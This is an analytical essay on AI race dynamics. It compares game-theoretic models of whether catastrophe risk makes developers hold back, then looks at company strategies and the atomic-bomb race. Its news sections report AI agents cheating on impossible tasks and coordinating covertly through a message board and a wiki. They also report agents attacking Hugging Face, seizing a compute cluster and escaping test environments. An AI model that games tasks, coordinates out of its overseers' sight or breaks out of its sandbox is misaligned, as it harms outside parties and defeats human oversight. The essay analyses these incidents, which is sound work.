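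This is a good reason to doubt that every gain in speed reduces safety, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A sensible developer will take every precaution that doesn't slow it down overall, whether or not it has rivals. The models are about the remaining precautions, which do slow it down. If there are few of these, a team gains little by skimping on them, and the risk is low. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to a high weight of capability, where two teams at moderate enmity run a risk of 10 percent or less.

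How much costly safety work companies keep doing under competition depends on which dangers their customers can see. If an AI makes mistakes every day, customers notice and can switch to a competitor. But they can't see a hidden goal that will matter only when the AI is powerful enough to act on it, and after a catastrophe it would be too late to switch. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are also not the company's customers.

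Even buyers who bear the danger may accept it when they are in a hurry. Stafford and colleagues cite the rapid modernisation of American military aircraft during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The armed forces had good reason to want safe planes, and they could see each crash. But customers will hardly notice if an AI developer spends months protecting its model from foreign spies or testing it for goals it may be hiding, and a rival that skips this work can release its model first.

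## Whether a worse catastrophe makes rivals hold back

Customers may overlook the dangers of a powerful AI, but the people racing to build it would also suffer in a catastrophe. Two recent models disagree about whether a bad enough catastrophe would frighten them into holding back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that rivals will deploy just as early however bad the catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues conclude that both sides will pause if it would be bad enough. The models disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back.

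### A cost that both sides bear

Tan models two players who can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, who pays an investment I. With probability p, the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Otherwise it produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. (Tan writes π for the chance of a safe outcome, which is 1 − p here.) The expected payoffs are

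leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I

follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

The follower suffers the catastrophe as much as the leader does, so both lines contain pD. When a player subtracts one payoff from the other to see whether leading is better, D disappears. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. As long as the follower's share is below one half, leading is better whenever V is above the preemption threshold,

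I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

With an investment of 1, a 20 percent risk and nothing for the loser, this threshold is 1.25, whether D is 10 or 100.

A player without a rival would instead compare deploying with not deploying at all. That player should deploy only if V is above the private threshold,

(I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p))

which rises from 3.75 to 26.25 as D goes from 10 to 100. A social planner who adds up both players' payoffs counts the catastrophe twice and requires V to be above

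(I + 2pD) / (1 − p)

or 6.25 and 51.25 in the same two cases. Even this planner is less cautious than humanity should be, because it ignores everyone except the two players.

Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and the private threshold the suicide region. In this region, a player deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If D is 10 and V is 3.7, deploying first is worth −0.04 and coming second is worth −2. Suppose each player knows that the other will deploy once V reaches 3.75. Each would then rather deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every lower value of V down to 1.25, where being first has no advantage. A larger D raises the private threshold but doesn't change the preemption threshold, so the suicide region grows.

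The region exists if the preemption threshold is below the private one:

I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)) < (I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p))

Multiplying both sides by (1 − S)(1 − p) and then subtracting I leaves S·I/(1 − 2S) < pD, so the condition is

D > S·I / ((1 − 2S)p)

If the loser gets nothing, any catastrophe with a positive cost is enough for the region to exist, but if the loser gets a quarter of the value, D must be above 2.5 in the example. Tan gives a different condition, D > ((1 − p)(1 − 2S)V − I)/p, which can't be right because it depends on V and neither threshold does. When S is zero, Tan's condition determines whether deploying at a particular V would be unprofitable for a player, not whether the region exists.

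Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The nuclear calculation assumes that a country that doesn't strike stays at peace, which is worth 0, while the AGI calculation assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, its rival will have done so. The contrast therefore comes from an assumption about the rival rather than from the weapons. A country that expected enemy missiles within the hour couldn't count on peace either, and it might strike first to weaken the attack. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats nuclear deterrence as a trust game for this reason, and argues that the AI race has much the same structure.

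### A cost that makes both sides pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, and it does so with probability p (15 percent). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by k = e^(p/σ), where σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about the technology. Greater uncertainty reduces the advantage from racing, so k is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and about 2.1 when σ is 0.2.

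Let q be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Their formulas then say that the state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/p)(1 − q)(1 − 1/k) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (W/p)(1 − p)(1 − q)(k − 1) − 1

When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing alone is worthwhile only when a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Keeping σ at 0.1 but reducing the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

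Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". In preemption, both states race. In trust, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In safe harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C that lead to each world under their formulas, for more and less even races, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
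|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | Never | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

In every row, a bad enough catastrophe ends the race. The catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad to end a lopsided race as a close one, because a front-runner can accept the risk of pausing whatever the laggard does, and the only danger left for the laggard is then its own recklessness. Even subversion, where the laggard keeps racing while the front-runner pauses, is safer than a race. When the front-runner has a 90 percent chance of winning, its pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent.

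Making a catastrophe more likely has a different effect from making it worse. If the risk from racing is 30 percent instead of 15, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. The second threshold rises because the model makes speed proportional to risk. A state that takes twice the risk gets twice the boost to its capability, and its odds of winning go up about twentyfold instead of 4.5-fold. This assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from skipped tests. But if the danger comes from nobody knowing how to control the technology, more danger need not mean more speed, and the threshold for pausing alone should not rise like this.

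The model doesn't measure how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up. But a government can found an institute because it worries about fraud or bioweapons, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Tan sees support for the opposite view in much the same period, since the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Both observations could fit Roussel and colleagues' model, because a government's fear can grow a great deal without reaching the threshold at which it would pause.

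### What holding back changes

The two results are consistent once we ask how much a player's own restraint lowers the risk. A player should race if its expected gain from the safe outcomes, after paying for any investment, is larger than D multiplied by the risk its racing adds. If racing adds no risk, D is multiplied by zero and drops out. If racing adds even one percentage point, a large enough D outweighs any fixed prize. (If the rival's AI would be more dangerous than one's own, racing can lower the risk, and Tan finds that a larger D is then a reason to hurry.)

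The table shows how one side's restraint changes the danger in four models. The models that use a probability set the risk from a racing winner at 15 percent. The two states in the last row are equally capable.

| Model | Effect of holding back if the rival races | Effect of holding back if the rival also holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None | Left out |
| Abraham and colleagues | None | Removes all the added danger |
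| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | None | Risk falls from 15% to 0% |
| Roussel and colleagues | Risk falls from 15% to 12.3% | Risk falls from 12.3% to 0% |

A side must fear catastrophe much more to pause alone than to pause together with its rival, because pausing while the rival races lowers the risk by less than three percentage points (last row).

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows both results in one payoff table. A large enough added danger c deters a country from accelerating alone, but once its rival accelerates, the country faces c whatever it does, so c cancels out of its decision, as D does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, because holding back would then remove some of the danger even if the rival kept racing, as it does for Roussel and colleagues.

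Tan leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If we add this outcome with a value of 0, the game in the suicide region becomes a trust game. The next table uses the same investment and risk as before, with V at 5. If a player waits, its rival may deploy. The last column shows how likely that must be for deploying first to be the better choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Deploying first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys | Deploying is better if the rival's chance of deploying is above |
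|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | −17 | −20 | 0 | 85% |
| 1,000 | −197 | −200 | 0 | 98.5% |

Deploying first is always worth three more than coming second, which is the cancellation effect. But when D is 10, a player also prefers deploying to a world where nobody does, so it deploys whatever it expects its rival to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 100, it deploys only if it is at least 85 percent sure that its rival would otherwise do so. A worse catastrophe therefore makes rivals hold back unless they are nearly certain that the other would deploy anyway. As the suicide region grows, which Tan presents as bad news, mutual restraint also becomes stable in cases where it was impossible before.

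*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* takes the same view of a race in which a mutual pause means nobody builds. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, rather than nine times, the risk needed to make the pause stable falls from the 10 percent mentioned earlier to 1 percent. These figures don't depend on how much either side fears losing, because nobody loses if nobody builds. That fear does matter in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where someone still finishes first after a mutual pause.

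With more rivals, each player has less reason to think its own restraint will prevent a catastrophe, so the situation is closer to Tan's. If one rival has an even chance of deploying, a player facing a D of 100 should wait. If three rivals each have an even chance and decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is 87.5 percent, and the player should deploy first. Tan notes that the cancellation also holds with many players.

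### Near and far from the finish line

Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while the newer model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default". But restraint can still matter for years after a race begins. D drops out only near the very end, when a rival has a system ready, will deploy it whatever the developer does, and would run the same risk as the developer would. Years earlier, a developer that slows down can still make the first system safer or encourage its rival to slow down too.

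Tan assumes that the remaining risk falls exponentially with time spent on safety research, so it halves at regular intervals. With D at 100 and the risk at 20 percent, if both players wait for one such interval, each avoids an expected loss of 10, more than three times what it gains by being first when V is 5. Tan's comparison of leader and follower leaves out this benefit because both deploy at the same level of safety. However, Tan accepts that a leader would again weigh the full loss from a catastrophe if it knew its rival was far from being able to deploy.

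But waiting is hard to sustain if everyone expects it to end. Suppose V grows faster than the danger falls. Both players can foresee when deploying alone will become profitable, and each has a reason to move just before the other. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best timing to later research, so the model does not predict when this would happen. Roussel and colleagues also model a single decision. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would be rational only until further safety work gained less than getting ahead of the rival.

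Abraham and colleagues go further and let two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each keeps to the baseline pace as long as the other does, and both accelerate permanently once either has. Suppose also that the two paces earn the same in the meantime. A country that breaks the arrangement gains only if AGI arrives in that very round, but it brings on the added danger c whenever AGI arrives. Their formula then implies that restraint is stable if

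c > h(½ − x)(A − B)

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With the numbers from the first section, the gain from accelerating alone is 1.8. If c is 1, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game restraint is stable until h reaches about 56 percent. If c is only 0.5, it breaks down at about 28 percent.

A worse catastrophe therefore lets restraint last until later in the race. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and restraint ends sooner if accelerating earns more money along the way, as it probably does for companies selling AI. Mutual acceleration also remains stable however bad the catastrophe would be, so fear alone can't stop two countries that already expect each other to accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that counting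 risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

At the end of 2026, no developer has a superintelligence ready to deploy, and an extra month of work on security or control can still make a developer's next system safer. So the models in which D matters fit the present better than Tan's does. Tan's model could suddenly fit better if two developers came within weeks of finishing equally dangerous superintelligences and neither expected the other to stop.

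### Would a limited disaster slow the race?

Tan argues that a "warning shot", such as an AI crashing financial markets or cutting power to hospitals, would not decisively change the race. Some people hope that a smaller disaster like this would frighten everyone into cooperating before a larger one happens. The players would raise their estimate of D, but D cancels, so Tan thinks a warning would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

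Even Tan's formulas don't fully support this. A warning can also change beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability does not cancel. If the players raise their estimate of the risk from 20 to 60 percent, the preemption threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, because the winner is less likely to receive the prize. A public warning can also make each player less certain that its rival will deploy. When D is 100, lowering that estimate from 90 to 80 percent makes waiting the better choice.

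The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test so far. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI had given its agents cybersecurity tasks, about a third of which were accidentally impossible. Around 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had set up and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, after other agents had gained control of one of its computing clusters. The attack caused no major damage, so it was much milder than the disasters Tan has in mind. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

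The first reactions supported Tan. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the model involved. Investors later complained that talk of a slowdown was a ploy by the leading companies to capture their regulators, according to Platformer.

Then some developers did slow down. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. In September another OpenAI model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The company again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according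 to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, citing safety and security concerns.

These pauses count against the strong claim that competition makes restraint impossible after a warning. They happened without any government first changing the payoffs. By mid-September, the official response listed by 80,000 Hours consisted of letters from Congress, a Senate investigation and an announced bill to ban superintelligence. More than 100 companies had also signed a cyber defence pledge, but it contained no binding commitments.

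The attack may not have been the only cause, though. OpenAI's August pause also followed tests suggesting that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Much of the harm from the attack also fell on OpenAI alone, which had to repair its systems, answer to Congress and face bad publicity. In Tan's model, a harm that only one player bears does not cancel. OpenAI may therefore have paused to protect itself rather than because it had come to fear a catastrophe for everyone.

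Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way, since the attack wasn't its own. But Anthropic had found three cases in which its models broke out of a test environment and intruded on real companies, so it had reasons of its own to worry about security. It also acted after the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. If that made it more confident that its rivals would hold back, its decision fits a trust game.

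The pauses also put little at risk, since eleven days is a small part of a lead of several months, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. In November METR still found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, although the models it measured may have gained much of their ability from training before the pauses. Companies gave up some training speed, but none had to decide whether to give up a finished superintelligence while a rival was about to deploy one, so Tan's prediction about that decision remains untested.

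A more destructive accident might have a larger effect, but other factors matter too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question which past warnings led to effective change, and why. Rivals must at least find out about the warning. In May and June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki to share answers and ways of escaping their test environments. The public learned of this only in September, when independent researchers published the evidence, so it could not make anyone more cautious at the time.

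## Racing to arrive before a more dangerous rival

The strongest argument for speed is that if somebody is going to build transformative AI anyway, a careful developer should get there first so that a reckless one doesn't. People who argue this can be indifferent to fame, profit and national power. They can value a safe loss as highly as a safe win (v = 1) and still want to hurry, because their aim is to make a catastrophe less likely. Doubts about the value of winning therefore don't weaken their argument. But they have to show that a careful developer finishing first would reduce the risk by enough to offset the risk added by hurrying.

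### The risk under each order of arrival

Suppose a careful developer's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability a and a reckless rival's with probability b, and that whoever finishes first ends the race. If the careful developer's chance of winning is q, the total risk is

qa + (1 − q)b

If a is 10 percent, b is 30 percent and each developer is equally likely to win, the total risk is 20 percent. If the careful developer could raise its chance of winning to 70 percent without raising a or b, the total would fall to 16 percent. But suppose it can only do this by cutting its safety tests short, and the rival responds by cutting its own, so that a and b each rise by five percentage points. The total is then 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21, so the careful developer's attempt to reduce the risk has raised it by one point.

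Racing lowers the total risk only if the gain in win probability, multiplied by the safety gap b − a, is larger than the risk that racing adds. Here that product is 0.2 × 0.2, or four percentage points, so haste that adds five points raises the total. With a safety gap of five points, the same 20-point gain in win probability would offset only one point of added risk. If the rival speeds up enough to restore even odds, the careful developer is no more likely to win than before, and the total risk rises to 25 percent.

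A developer may overlook this because racing can still be good for the developer itself. If it values a safe loss at 0.5, racing raises its expected value from 0.625 to about 0.69, even though the world's risk rises from 20 to 21 percent. The developer would gain from racing if it valued a safe loss at anything below about 0.94. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell from the choice to race alone whether a company sincerely wants to make everyone safer or just wants to win.

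All this assumes that the first arrival ends the race. If the rival carries on and finishes later, the world faces both risks. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one AI causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 percent, whoever finishes first. Racing that adds five points to each risk then raises the total to about 45 percent, with no benefit. The table shows how the total depends on whether the winner stops the other developer.

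| Who would stop the other after finishing first | Careful developer first | Reckless developer first |
|---|---|---|
| Either of them | 10% | 30% |
| Either of them, but only half the time | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Neither | 37% | 37% |
| Only the reckless one | 37% | 30% |

The last row describes a careful developer with scruples about using force and a reckless rival with none. In that case, the world is safer if the rival wins, because there is one dangerous AI rather than two.

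The winner might also protect people without stopping anyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If such a defence halved the reckless developer's risk to 15 percent, the total risk when the careful developer finishes first would be 23.5 percent, the same as if the careful developer stopped its rival half the time. The defence would have to be ready before the rival finishes, and a lead of a few weeks may not be long enough.

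Stopping a foreign rival outright would take a government's help or something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman warned that a developer known to want that kind of power gives its rivals a reason to hurry or to sabotage it. Racing to save the world is therefore justified only if the developer really is safer than its rivals, hurrying adds little risk, and the winner is both able and willing to stop everyone else.

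### The saviour premium

In Tan's basic model, the cost of a catastrophe D cancels out because both players suffer it whoever deploys. It no longer cancels if a player thinks its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own. When the loser gets no share of the prize, Tan finds that deploying first is better than coming second by

(1 − a)V − I + D(b − a)

in the notation used here, where V is the value of a safe AI and I the investment. Tan calls the last term, the cost of a catastrophe times the safety gap, the saviour premium. With a gap of 20 points, the premium is 2 if D is 10 and 20 if D is 100. The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to go first.

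The premium also lowers the minimum value at which the developer prefers deploying an AI to coming second. With an investment of 1 and a 10 percent risk, that minimum is 1.11 if D is zero and falls to zero when D reaches 5. If D is higher still, the developer would rather deploy an AI that earns nothing than let the rival deploy.

Suppose it is also possible that nobody deploys, which is again worth 0. The developer then has to consider how likely its rival is to deploy. With D at 100 and V at 5, deploying first is worth −6.5 and letting the rival deploy is worth −30, so the developer should wait only if it thinks the rival's chance of deploying is below about 22 percent. In the version without a safety gap, where both sides ran a 20 percent risk, it could wait as long as that chance was below 85 percent.

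A greater fear of catastrophe does little to deter a developer from going first if it thinks it is safer than its rival. As D grows, the threshold approaches a/b, which is one third here. Without a safety gap, it would approach certainty. A developer that thinks itself three times as safe as its rival will therefore go first if it sees about a one-in-three chance that the rival won't wait. This is reasonable if it is right about the safety gap.

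### When both sides think they are the safer one

A developer can easily misjudge how much more dangerous its rival is, because it sees its own precautions from the inside and knows its rival's mostly from rumours and accidents. Suppose two developers care only about preventing a catastrophe, and each believes that it would have a 10 percent chance of causing one if it won, while its rival would have a 30 percent chance. Racing alone raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and if either or both race, both risks rise by three percentage points. Each developer then puts the total risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if neither races, 19 percent if it races alone, 27 percent if only its rival races, and 23 percent if both do.

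Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both developers would prefer that neither raced. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither has a selfish motive. If racing added five points of risk instead of three, racing alone would bring the total risk to 21 percent, and they would be in a trust game. At least one of them is also wrong to think its rival is more dangerous. If both would have a 20 percent risk without a race, who wins makes no difference to safety, and their race only raises the risk to 23 percent.

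Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. The curse can arise when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Suppose five developers could each deploy a system that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it's safe enough. The chance that at least one deploys it is 41 percent.

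Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but either can occur without the other. The five developers could be friends who have never thought about overtaking one another and still be subject to the curse. A saviour premium can exist without any error, since one developer may really be safer than the rest. The combination is worse than either alone, because the developer that most overrates its own safety also believes it has the largest premium, so it is especially likely to rush.

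Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide instead of relying only on their own judgement. A developer that thinks it is the safest should ask how often developers who think so are right. If five developers each think they are the safest, at most one of them is right. Evidence that outsiders can check would justify more confidence, but a sincere belief that one's own company is more responsible would not.

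Some evidence suggests that the gap between a and b is smaller than the companies might like. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned against treating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as one company's failure. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. If the danger comes mostly from methods that all developers share, a and b are close and it matters little who arrives first.

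### How the companies have used the argument

OpenAI began with this argument. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. But it also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. That clause sensibly addresses the problem of two developers who each race to protect the world from the other, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious.

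In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted a greater emphasis on safety left to found Anthropic. Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, in 2023. Tan notes that Musk presented it as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each justify their speed by believing they are safer than their rivals, which can't be true of all three. Whatever each has done for safety, companies founded on this argument have also added several contenders to a field that Google dominated.

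Anthropic's version of this argument has changed over time. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, spoke of competitors "blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

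By November Amodei was rejecting part of the argument. Amodei wrote that Anthropic uses "Race to the Top" to mean proving that a company can act responsibly and making other companies want to copy it, not hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

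This strategy lowers b rather than raising q. In the first example, persuading the reckless developer to cut its risk from 30 to 25 percent lowers the total from 20 to 17.5 percent, even if nobody's chance of winning changes. Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses that admission to argue that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place. In the terms used here, Mowshowitz thinks *a* is still too high and the harm from hurrying too great.

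Other critics doubt the motives of those who make the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the head of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and concludes that the story of a race benefits the companies that tell it. A company that profits from thinking itself the safest may still be right, but its interest is one more reason to ask for outside evidence.

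Amodei still uses the argument about countries. The November essay says that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 to support the view that democracies must lead. This is mainly a claim about what a victorious government would do with AI it controls. It affects how bad it would be to lose to a rival that keeps control of its AI, but doesn't show that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control. A government could accept the claim and still find that the added danger of accidents from racing outweighs the benefit of a better winner.

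### Gaining a lead now and spending it later

Some advocates of speed promise to slow down once they are safely ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety and that the greatest danger lies in a tight race. Amodei made a similar point to the newsletter ChinaTalk when asked how someone who had warned about races could support export controls on chips. He saw no contradiction, because his worry was about the United States and China being equally matched.

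In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If each year of such work halved a risk that started at 20 percent, two years would reduce it to 5 percent and one year to 10 percent, but nine months would reduce it only to about 12 percent and three months to about 17 percent. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that China's best models are three to six months behind America's. On these assumptions, a leader that spent all of that time on safety would still face most of the original risk.

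Racing for a longer lead also adds risk. If it raises the starting risk from 20 to 25 percent, the developer needs almost four extra months of safety work just to get back to 20 percent. Racing helps only if the developer's lead grows by more than that and it uses the extra time for safety. It might hesitate to use the whole lead this way, because it would then be level with its rival, which is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

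If AI does most of the research, a few months of work on reducing the danger might achieve more than it used to. But the faster work is useful only if people can check it and if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as research on making AI more powerful. Otherwise the danger grows during those months.

In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of a catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is more than most advocates of racing offer, but the promise may never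 take effect, because the leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic might never have clear evidence that it is alone. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit the company to doing so.

Leaders have a mixed record so far. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, partly because it feared setting off a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

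The training delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a clearer case. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any specific incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The delay therefore looks more like a leader choosing to give up part of its lead than a company fixing a fault.

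Six weeks is not much, though. If a year of safety work halves the risk, six weeks would lower it from 20 to about 18.5 percent. The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much either. The company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. This counts against the idea that investors always punish caution, but it also means nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would accept a very expensive delay.

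A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to give democracies a buffer of a few years to build AI more carefully. In the formula, this raises q without directly raising a, so it is more attractive than cutting safety tests. It could still lead China to take more risks to catch up.

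The United States may already have enough of a lead to be more careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while America has ten times as much computing power as China. A delay of a year or two would set the United States back far more than those measures would. But the estimate suggests that competition with China doesn't justify a government's skipping ordinary precautions.

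### The race against a German bomb

The atomic bomb project is the best historical test of the argument, because many of its scientists joined to build a bomb before Germany did. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The scientists feared what Hitler would do with a bomb more than they feared an accident, and few people would dispute that a bomb was more dangerous in his hands than in America's.

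The project also began with something like the unilateralist's curse. Early in 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, which could work only if everyone agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Within days of its April paper, two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German War Ministry about nuclear explosives.

Germany turned out not to be a serious rival. In 1942, as the Americans prepared to build on an industrial scale, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The Allies didn't know this, and starting the project was reasonable given what they knew, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was very important to prevent. They also slowed Germany's reactor research by sabotaging the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water.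 Like export controls today, the sabotage improved their chance of winning without making their own bomb any more dangerous.

The argument lost its force in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. With no rival to beat, q was already close to 1, and hurrying could not raise it. Yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience after learning that Germany had no bomb project. He later recalled that colleagues who stayed said they were curious whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

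Some of those reasons were serious, but they weren't why the project began. By 1944 it had a huge staff, enormous factories and a new purpose. A company that says it is racing only because of a reckless rival should therefore say in advance what it would do if that rival were no longer a threat.

Winning did not end the race either, because the scientists' effort to beat Hitler helped start a race with Stalin. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee with sweeping powers, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States had a four-year lead, much longer than any AI developer has now, but it was unwilling to go to war to keep its monopoly and found no other way to keep it.

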